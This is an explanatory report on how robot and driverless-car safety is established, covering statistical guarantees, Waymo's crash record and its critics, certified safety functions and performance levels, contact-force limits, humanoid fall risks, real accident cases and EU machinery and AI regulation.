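Suppose a robot maker records 99 people walking through a workshop and, for each person, notes the largest error in the predicted path over two seconds. The 95th smallest of these errors is 0.4 m. If the next person resembles the recorded ones, that person's error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% probability of being at most 0.4 m. The robot can therefore keep clear of everything within 0.4 m of the predicted path. This method works even with a poor predictor, but the margin will be wide.

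The ranking argument needs the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Vincent and colleagues note that this is a weaker condition than independence. The condition fails if people behave differently around the robot than they did during the recording, for example by stepping aside when it approaches. The margin may also be too small for a child in the workshop, even if the recordings include a few children, because the 95% is an average over everyone. If one person in ten is a child, the margin could be wide enough for 99% of adults but only 59% of children.

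*Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning* (Kehler, 2025) applies the idea to a robot's own movements. Some fast planners use a formula that pulls the robot towards its goal and pushes it away from obstacles, so the robot can get stuck, just as one with a barrier-function filter can stop in front of a pillar. Kehler's algorithm simulates motion from nearby positions to estimate which ones lead to the goal, and changes the planner's equations to keep the robot in those positions. Conformal prediction calibrates a quick test for whether a position leads to the goal. In simulation, the algorithm made a ground robot and a wheeled robot with an arm more reliable. Its guarantee is about reaching the goal in simulated surroundings, so any error in the simulator affects it too.

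### Sampling while the robot runs

A shield can also collect its statistics during operation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) describes a shield that keeps a backup controller, as Thumm and Althoff's does, but tests it with random simulations. Before each command, the shield runs K simulations of one step of the policy followed by the backup, each with random disturbances. The robot follows the policy only if every simulation reaches a safe resting state, such as a parked car or a landed drone.

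The number of simulations comes from the zero-failure bound. To be wrong with probability at most δ when it concludes that the backup works with probability at least 1 − ε, the shield needs

(1 − ε)ᴷ ≤ δ

With ε and δ both at 1%, K is 459 simulations for a single step. For a guarantee that lasts indefinitely, the permitted risks at all steps must add up to no more than 1%, so Bastani and colleagues reduce the permitted risk at each step. By the hundredth step, their formula requires more than 23 million simulations before one command. They expect practical systems to keep ε and δ constant and accept a separate guarantee for each step. At 1% per step, the theorem gives no useful limit on the total risk beyond a hundred steps, or ten seconds for a robot that decides ten times a second, though the actual risk may be much lower.

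The theorem assumes a known model of the robot plus random disturbances of limited size, drawn independently from a known distribution. A heavier load breaks this assumption because it pushes the robot the same way at every step. The simulations don't include this push, so all 459 may end safely while the real robot fails to stop.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have a far longer public record than the robot arms in these experiments. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far a fleet would have to drive to compare its death rate with that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the fleet's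 death rate equaled the human rate, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the national death rate Kalra and Paddock used, crashes involving human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance. That is too few for a useful comparison, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. It publishes rates for more common crashes instead.

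| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or comparison vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments matter because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco by this measure, but only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, and the gap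 is larger in San Francisco mainly because human drivers there crash more often.

Another adjustment accounts for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company does not apply this correction to serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably understates its advantage in those categories. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

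Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the about 58 its benchmark predicts, so the result rests on about three crashes. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. That is still strong evidence of an improvement, but one more serious crash would lower the estimate from 95% to 93%.

### What independent researchers and critics make of the record

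The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

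The study could not calculate a rate for any other company because operators have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common measure for safety claims. Crash counts also depend on what qualifies as a crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) notes that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months. The company's entire record contains only about 180 injury crashes, and in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

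Some critics quoted by Infobae object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with expensive sensors and automatic braking might beat it even if the driving software were no better. In reply, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than the human fleet as a whole. The similar figures suggest that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The study does not separate attentive drivers from drunk or distracted ones, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to do so.

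A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans compared Waymo with professional ride-hail drivers in New York City. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, it found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but 1.5 times the rate of crashes that caused death or serious injury. A single incident accounts for a third of the evidence for that higher rate. If there were three crashes in all, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the data are consistent with Waymo being either much safer or much more dangerous than those drivers. The benchmark is reasonable for New York, but the claim needs data from more crashes.

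Phil Koopman made a similar point against Waymo in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 rides a week, so it would cover the same distance in about two years. This growth has made Kalra and Paddock's mileage attainable for one company, but most of the miles are therefore recent, and the cars have changed along the way.

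### What the average leaves out

A crash rate counts a dangerous act only if it leads to a crash. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars near school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the company issued a software recall in December 2025, and that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The company says it has received no citations since March 2026. A few dozen violations is a small number over 271 million miles, but hitting a child would be among the worst outcomes a car could cause.

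The record also pools every version of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. Strictly, though, each release that changes how the car drives is a new policy with its own record. Against the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show an improvement. Waymo's fleet can drive that far in weeks. For fatal crashes, the count toward Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would restart with each release. Waymo therefore relies on separate tests and a written safety case to approve new software, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

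The confidence intervals also leave out a risk from shared software. Their calculation assumes that crashes are independent, which is a fair approximation for thousands of human drivers. But if an update makes every car misread the same temporary road sign, many cars can fail on the same day, and a long record from before the update would not show that risk.

The record of a small robot fleet is a better guide to how often failures happen than to how severe they can be. If an arm drops a cup once a day, a month of records will give a precise drop rate but may contain no information about whether the arm can break someone's wrist. Counting near misses, such as hard stops close to a person, gives more data, but this helps only if near misses and injuries have the same causes. An engineer has to argue for that in each case.

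### When a record is worth more than a proof

Nearly half of the injury crashes in the Waymo data, 88 in all, were rear-end collisions. In some, another driver may have hit a Waymo that had already stopped. The stopped car would count as safe under Mitsch and colleagues' passive safety theorem, but the injury is still in the crash record. The record also reflects behavior that nobody has formalized, including how the cars respond when someone else runs a red light. The cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while the benchmark predicts 404.

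Suppose a fleet of robot arms injures people ten times per million hours: once because a joint overshoots, five times because a camera misses a hand, and four times because an arm drops something. Joints proven never to overshoot would reduce the total to nine. If a competitor's arms had worked 3 million hours in similar factories without an injury, a buyer could be about 95% confident that their injury rate from all causes was below one per million hours. The competitor's arms would be the better choice even if nobody had proved anything about them.

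If the competitor fits a heavier gripper, an engineer with a proof about the joints can recalculate the braking point for the new mass. The record of 3 million hours can't be adjusted this way, so either someone has to show that the extra weight makes no difference to injuries, or the fleet has to collect a new record.

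## Certified safety functions and accident reports

A robot's emergency stop is one of several certified safety functions that run on their own hardware, separate from the robot's policy. Retraining the policy can make the robot's accident record out of date, but it doesn't change how the emergency stop works.

### What the safety functions do

The most basic function is safe torque off (STO), in which the motor drive stops supplying the current that turns the motor, whatever the policy commands. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for its drives, explains that STO is meant to prevent an unintended start, and that the motor coasts to a stop if no external force acts on it. Gravity is an external force, so a robot arm also needs brakes that close when the power is cut.

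Safe stop 1 brakes the motor under power and then applies safe torque off (STO). Safe stop 2 also brakes the motor but then holds it in position with the power on. Safely limited speed and safely limited position monitor limits by comparing sensor readings with a fixed value. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* describes stopping the motor as the usual reaction to a violation.

A monitor of this kind reacts only after the joint has passed the monitored value. The hypothetical joint from the braking example has a limit of 2.5 rad and needs 0.42 rad to stop from 2 rad/s, including a 10 ms delay, so its position monitor must trip at 2.08 rad. The joint then cannot use the last 0.42 rad of its range even when it moves slowly, whereas a filter based on the braking condition would allow slow movement there. The monitor is, however, simple enough to build twice and test thoroughly.

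The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 lists the safety functions that an industrial robot needs. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default performance levels (PL) for some. The emergency stop, which a person triggers, needs PL c. The protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers, needs PL d. So does reduced speed, which limits the robot to 250 mm/s. The emergency stop probably has the lower level because it is a backup for the automatic functions and works only if someone presses the button in time.

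### How a performance level is reached

A performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide to ISO 13849-1 from the German accident insurers' research institute, give these ranges:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
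| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

A failure is dangerous if the function would no longer work when someone needed it. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily counts as safe. If 1,000 robots each work 4,000 hours a year, a PL d function will fail dangerously between 0.4 and 4 times a year across the fleet. An injury follows only if someone needs the function before anyone notices the failure.

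The level depends first on the architecture. The standard sorts architectures into five categories, each with a maximum level. A channel is a chain of sensor, logic and switch that can carry out the function by itself.

| Category | Typical structure | Effect of a fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | The function may be lost | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The function may be lost, but less often | c |
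| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | The function may be lost until the next test | d |
| 3 | Two channels that monitor each other | One fault does not disable the function, but several undetected ones can | e |
| 4 | Two channels with more thorough monitoring | Neither one fault nor a build-up of undetected faults disables the function | e |

The next ingredient is the reliability of the components, which engineers express as the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD). Suppose each channel of a speed monitor has an encoder with an MTTFD of 100 years, a processor with 150 years and a switching element with 75 years. Their failure rates add up:

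1/MTTFD = 1/100 + 1/150 + 1/75 = 0.03 per year

The channel's MTTFD is therefore 33 years, in the standard's "high" class of 30 to 100 years. Hauke and colleagues stress that this is a mean, not a guaranteed minimum. At a constant failure rate, about 45% of such channels would fail dangerously within the standard's assumed 20-year working life. The rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so a single channel without tests reaches only PL b.

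Diagnostics are the third ingredient. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. Suppose the monitor has two of these channels and a DC of 90%, and that the robot stops whenever a test finds a fault. The function is then lost in two main ways. One channel can fail without being noticed, followed by the other, or a single cause such as overheating can disable both at once. If λ is the failure rate of a channel, T the working life and β the share of failures with a common cause, the hourly rate is roughly

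λ × (1 − DC)λ × T + βλ

With T at 175,000 hours and β at 2%, this is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. The standard's tables come from a more detailed model based on the same reasoning.

The value of β comes from a checklist. An engineer gets 15 points for separating the wiring of the channels, 20 for building them with different technology, and so on up to 100. The standard requires 65 points, which it equates with a β of 2%. If β were 10%, the rate in the example would double to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Many of the component figures are also estimates. When a database lists only the overall failure rate, engineers commonly assume that half of the failures are dangerous.

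The result is hard to check by testing the finished controller, because confirming even the highest failure rate allowed in PL d would take 3 million hours without a failure. A performance level is therefore a calculated rate and, unlike the bounds from trials, has no confidence level.

### Where the "deterministic" layer is statistical

A deterministic safety controller follows fixed rules, but its hardware can still fail. Performance level d (PL d) allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours.

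The category is a deterministic claim. To show that no single fault disables a category 3 function, an engineer goes through a list of possible faults and checks that the function survives each one. This resembles a proof, with the fault list as its assumptions. Engineers may leave a fault off the list if they can justify calling it too improbable to matter. The calculation then treats the component as never failing in that way.

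The hourly rate also leaves out software errors. If a programmer enters the wrong speed limit, the function fails every time, and two channels that run the same program fail together. ISO 13849-1 sets requirements for how people write the software, from specification through module testing to validation, but gives no error rate for the result.

Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, safety functions generally had to reach performance level (PL) d with a category 3 architecture. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft of the new edition, a product manager described an alternative that drops the category requirement if the function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and meets SIL 2, a comparable grade from a related standard. ELE Times calculates that a single channel with tests would need a mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD)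 of 62 years and diagnostic coverage (DC) of 90%, while two channels with a DC of only 60% would need an MTTFD of 43 years each.

This alternative replaces a guarantee against any single fault with a limit on how often faults disable the function. The average risk may be no higher, because the single channel has better components and tests. But one fault can now disable the function until the next test, so the robot's safety depends more on the accuracy of the component data. ELE Times expects the change to lower costs and make new sensors easier to use.

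According to IBF Solutions, the safety functions of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only PL b. For all other robots, designers can depart from the default levels if they carry out a more extensive risk assessment.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

Some robots work without a fence because they keep the force of any contact low. The force limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, which divides the body into 29 regions and sets the limits at the onset of pain. The specification permits higher forces in transient contact, such as bumping a hand that can move away, than in quasi-static contact, such as clamping a hand against a table. For both the hand and the chest, the limit is 140 N in quasi-static contact and 280 N in transient contact. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, notes that the specification doesn't permit impacts to the head and neck.

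A robot cannot control the force of a collision directly, so the engineer has to convert the limit into a speed. The specification treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact, as Robotiq's *The New ISO/TS 15066 is Now Out, What's Next?* explains. If the robot and the body part approach each other at speed v, setting the energy of that motion equal to the energy in the compressed spring gives

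½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μk)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of the body part and the robot through 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot. Under the specification, m_robot is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full payload.

Suppose an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 5 kg, so m_robot is 15 kg. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and, according to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a stiffness of 75 N/mm. This gives μ = 0.58 kg and

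v = 280/√(0.58 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s

The chest is softer, at 25 N/mm, but its effective mass of 40 kg means it doesn't move out of the way as easily. The permitted speed falls to 0.54 m/s. If the hand is clamped, it cannot move away, so μ becomes the robot's full 15 kg. With the lower limit of 140 N, the same energy calculation gives 0.13 m/s, not counting any further push from the motors. The "reduced speed" of 250 mm/s would exceed the clamping limit in this example, so a low speed limit doesn't replace an assessment of where the robot could trap someone.

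Sharp edges need a separate limit on pressure. DGUV (2019), a study for the German accident insurers, combines the force and pressure limits into a curve of permitted force against contact area, which rises in proportion to the area until it reaches the force limit. If the pressure limit were 200 N/cm², an edge with a contact area of 0.1 cm² could press with only 20 N, while a pad of 1 cm² could press with the full force limit of 140 N.

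To check a finished installation, an engineer puts a measuring device where the body part would be and lets the robot hit it. The device contains a spring whose stiffness often differs from that of the body part, so DGUV provides a table for converting the readings. Without this conversion, a device softer than a hand would show a lower peak force than the hand would experience.

The limits are less certain than their use in standards suggests. A project at the University of Mainz tested the pain thresholds of 100 volunteers with a small angular plunger, and the results supplied pressure limits for clamping. Other values came from published injury data. DGUV describes a later project that exposed more than 100 people to pendulum impacts and pressure from a hand-held gauge, and calculated new limits for all 29 body regions. Its researchers call the older limits preliminary, because no experiments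 with people had verified them.

Force limits also do little to address hazards from what the robot is holding. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot with a knife would be acceptable. The blade may violate the limits even when the arm's own surfaces meet all of them.

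### A certified arm without a fence

According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the testing company SGS Fimko has certified an arm that works at up to 10 m/s without a fence. It carries up to 5 kg, reaches 90 cm and has 47 safety functions, all at PL d. Its sensors detect objects within its operating range, and the arm adjusts its speed. Mantis calls it the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with such a certificate.

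At its full speed of 10 m/s, this arm's 5 kg payload has 250 J of kinetic energy, about 500 times the limit calculated above for a free hand, so the arm has to slow down before anyone is close enough to touch it. If the sensors and electronics took 0.1 s to react, the tip would travel 1 m in that time, more than the arm's reach.

PL d means that the hardware behind each function should rarely fail dangerously. Whether the robot can stop in time depends on the range of its sensors, which objects they detect and how quickly the arm brakes, and the announcement gives no figures for these. The number of functions does not measure safety, because one missing function can matter more than 46 working ones. The certificate is for ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself. Whoever installs the robot with a gripper and sharp parts still has to assess that combination under ISO 10218-2.

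### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

STO and brakes stop a robot arm, but they make a two-legged robot fall over. If a 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid's center of mass drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 550 J, whereas the bump that ISO/TS 15066 permits against a chest transfers about 1.6 J.

The robot also falls quickly. A stiff robot with its center of mass 0.9 m above its feet behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and its tilt doubles about every 0.2 s. It takes less than a second to go from a lean of 1 degree to 10 degrees, and any backup has to detect the fault and act within that time.

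Just as safe stop 1 slows a single motor before removing torque, a robot could use its remaining power to kneel or sit before removing torque from its joints. Like Neura's controlled collapse, this needs working sensors, computers and enough working joints, so balance becomes a safety function. Brandt argues in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that such robots may need up to PL e in some settings, with redundancy and certified components. He is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which competes with humanoid makers, but the arithmetic supports his concern.

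Suppose each leg has six joints, each with an MTTFD of 100 years, and the failure of any joint causes a fall. The twelve joints together have an MTTFD of 8.3 years, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is PL a. To reach PL d this way, each joint would need an MTTFD of about 1,400 years. The practical alternative is a robot that can land safely with one failed joint. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, identifies control that tolerates hardware failures and falls as a recent research trend.

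The software is another obstacle. So far, the certified layer has been simple and separate from the policy, but a robot that must keep balancing during a stop cannot switch off its balance controller. If that controller is a neural network, as in Figure AI's humanoid, developers must either show that it meets the requirements for safety software or build a second controller to take over for the landing.

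Some makers avoid the problem with a wheeled base, and others separate the robot from people. Mint reports that Agility's humanoids at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. The cage protects people even if a robot falls, but it prevents the close cooperation that humanoid makers advertise. Fort Robotics, which makes safety controllers, combines the robot's own sensors with others mounted around the workspace so that the robot can react to a person's position and pose.

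Even a robot that cannot fall may cause harm by stopping at the wrong moment, such as while holding a heavy part above someone. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to end each action, then interrupt the robot at random points and check that it ends the action that way. These trials provide evidence about the safe state itself.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

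No ISO safety standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, as quoted by BSI, Britain's standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

The new standard will apply to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO limits it to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited. The standard excludes homes and robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. Part 2 will cover installing such robots for a particular job.

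ISO approved the project in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the American trade group A3 told ZDNet Korea (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish around May 2028. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, where committee members comment on the text. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* lists a wider ISO vote and final approval among the later steps. Until publication, makers have to adapt standards written for machines that stay upright without power.

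### Which assumptions failed in real accidents

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Larry Layne (2023) of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 deaths through a keyword search of the national register of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of these workers were maintaining a robot at the time.

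The usual safeguards for a stationary robot are a fence, a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it, and a procedure for locking off the power before maintenance. They depend on nobody being within reach while the robot can move at full speed. That condition doesn't hold during maintenance, because technicians have to enter the cell and sometimes need the robot powered to find a fault. DGUV's *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* treats safely limited speed as a protection for such work when the guards are disabled. Layne's totals don't show which safeguards were present in each case, so we cannot use them to determine how many deaths a particular function would have prevented.

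In 2015 a robot killed a maintenance technician at an auto-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. Her husband alleged in a lawsuit that the robot had entered her section of the line from a neighboring one, which the safety system should have prevented. If that is right, the safeguard depended on the assumption that stopping the robots in one section made that section safe. A monitored position limit on the neighboring robot would have addressed this failure of separation directly.

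In July 2022 a chess-playing robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent at a tournament in Moscow. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics says, second-hand, that the boy had not moved his hand away before the robot made its move. Russian chess officials said he had broken a rule to wait for the robot. The safeguard they described depended on a child always following that rule. A sensor that stopped the arm whenever a hand was over the board would not have depended on this. A force limit would also have helped, but only if it was set to the lower limit for clamping. Cutting the power might not have freed the finger, since a gripper can stay closed when its motor stops.

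The 2023 death in South Korea happened at a vegetable-packing center in South Gyeongsang province, where a robot that moved boxes of peppers crushed a man in his forties. He worked for the company that had installed the robot and was there to check it. A police investigator told the Associated Press that video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. The investigator said the machine was not sophisticated enough to have mistaken him for a box, as early news reports had claimed. On the police account, the control rule worked as written, but it was based on the assumptions that anything that set off the sensor was a box ready for lifting and that nobody was standing beside it. The robot still had power while the man was within its reach, whatever guards the site had.

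None of these accounts mentions a random hardware failure in a certified safety function, so a higher performance level would probably not have prevented these injuries. The injuries seem to have happened because safety functions were missing or because people were where the designers had assumed nobody would be.

Humanoids have had fewer reported accidents, and the public evidence consists mostly of videos. In one from July 2025, a Unitree humanoid thrashed its limbs while hanging from a frame. Its operators said they had started a whole-body policy while its feet were off the ground. The policy needed ground contact to balance, and apparently nothing checked for contact before the motors received power. The frame stopped the robot from falling but did nothing to keep its arms away from people nearby.

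A former head of product safety at Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit filed in November 2025 that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure AI rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the claims about force are true, contact limits could not protect people from the robots at full power, so the robots would need to keep their distance or slow down.

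Mint's report from July 2026 mentions a humanoid that danced out of control at a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. It doesn't describe the safeguards on either robot. The child was evidently within reach of the robot's leg, so any plan to keep the audience at a distance had failed. The restaurant robot kept moving when it should have stopped, and an emergency stop would have helped only if someone could reach it safely. ISO 25785-1 would not apply to either place because both were open to the public.

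Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. We can't calculate an injury rate from that without knowing how many hours these robots have spent near people, and many of them still work behind barriers.

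## What regulators accept as evidence of safety

The European Union, the United States and China all allow companies to sell robots without a mathematical proof of safety. The European Union asks makers for a risk assessment backed by calculations and tests, and it also requires an outside assessor for some safety systems that use machine learning. The United States leaves more of the judgment about safety until after an accident. China has concentrated on writing standards.

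### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers industrial robots, but not road vehicles or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances, so a home robot that counts as an appliance may fall under other product rules.

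Before selling a robot, the maker has to assess its risks, show how the design meets the essential requirements, and sign a declaration. The technical file must include the results of "design calculations, tests, inspections and examinations". If an autonomous robot's safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data and how the developers tested the system. Authorities can demand the safety software's source code if they need it to check compliance. A proof that an arm brakes in time could presumably serve as a design calculation, but the Regulation doesn't require a proof or set a permitted failure rate. Such rates come from standards, for example the performance levels of ISO 13849-1.

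Many of the essential requirements are worded as absolutes. Hardware faults and errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and an autonomous robot with self-evolving behavior must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Read literally, these are deterministic guarantees, and no real controller could meet the rule on hardware faults, because even PL e allows some dangerous failures. The requirements are workable because, under a general principle, a design that can't fully meet an objective given the state of the art must come as close to it as possible.

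The limit on movement space suits formal proof because an engineer can write the permitted region as a safe set. The limit on tasks is harder to express this way. For example, a kitchen robot that hands someone a knife blade-first stays within its movement space and is arguably doing its task.

Two-legged robots have difficulty meeting some of the requirements, because a machine must be stable enough not to fall and a power failure must not create a hazard. The Regulation waives the emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk. It also lets a machine stop with its motors powered if it monitors and maintains the stop, so a humanoid could keep balancing while stopped. Its maker would still have to explain what happens when the battery fails, and the planned ISO 25785-1 may eventually provide a method.

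### When an outside body must assess a robot

Most makers assess their own machines. For some products they need a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess conformity. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists these products in two parts. Robots as such are not on the list, but Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The outcome for a robot depends on what its learned parts do:

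| Product or system | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a learned task policy and conventional safety functions | Not listed | The maker |
| Conventional person detector, sold separately | Part B | The maker if harmonized standards cover every relevant requirement, otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving person detector that triggers the stop | Part A | A notified body |
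| Self-evolving balance controller that protects people from a fall | Probably Part A | A notified body |

Type-examination is the most common procedure for series products. The notified body studies the technical file, examines a sample machine and carries out or commissions tests. Its certificate lasts at most five years.

Harmonized standards are European standards whose references the European Commission has published for a particular law. A maker who follows them can presume that the product meets the requirements they cover. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, show that the first such list for the new Regulation was still pending in April 2026. They also confirm that a Part B product needs a notified body if no harmonized standard covers all the relevant requirements. Without the list, even a conventional person detector may need outside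 assessment. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) recommends using existing technical standards for risk assessments and considering the state of science to avoid liability.

When deciding which products go on the list, the Commission must consider accidents and "close calls", with injury data from at least the previous four years. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, it lacks harmonized standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions seem to apply to learned safety functions, so better standards and methods could justify moving them to Part B.

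The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues for a broader reading, in which a network with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek, a testing company, would gain customers from the broader reading. The Regulation's reference to a machine's "intended evolution" after it reaches the market fits the narrow reading better.

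The choice matters because most networks in today's robots don't learn after sale. On the narrow reading, a maker could build a fixed network into a robot to detect hands and assess it without outside help. But fixing a network's parameters doesn't make it easier to show that the network recognizes a hand in a glove, so the broad reading seems to serve the rule's purpose better. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that, as of October 2026, the editors of the Commission's official guide had not agreed on its text about AI safety functions. The official guide will not be legally binding in any case.

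Software updates raise a similar problem. Under the Regulation, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the maker did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Retraining a task policy is therefore not a substantial modification if the maker planned it, even though the old policy's trial results may not apply to the new one.

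### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. If a machine needs an outside assessment, an AI system is high-risk when it is the machine itself or one of its safety components. Under the Act's original text, makers of such robots would have had to meet these duties as well as those in the Machinery Regulation. Perlo and colleagues criticized this combination in 2025 as confusing and tangled.

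The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and removed most of the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

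The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Makers of robots with high-risk AI would then have to keep collecting field data, whereas the Machinery Regulation currently requires mainly evidence from before the sale.

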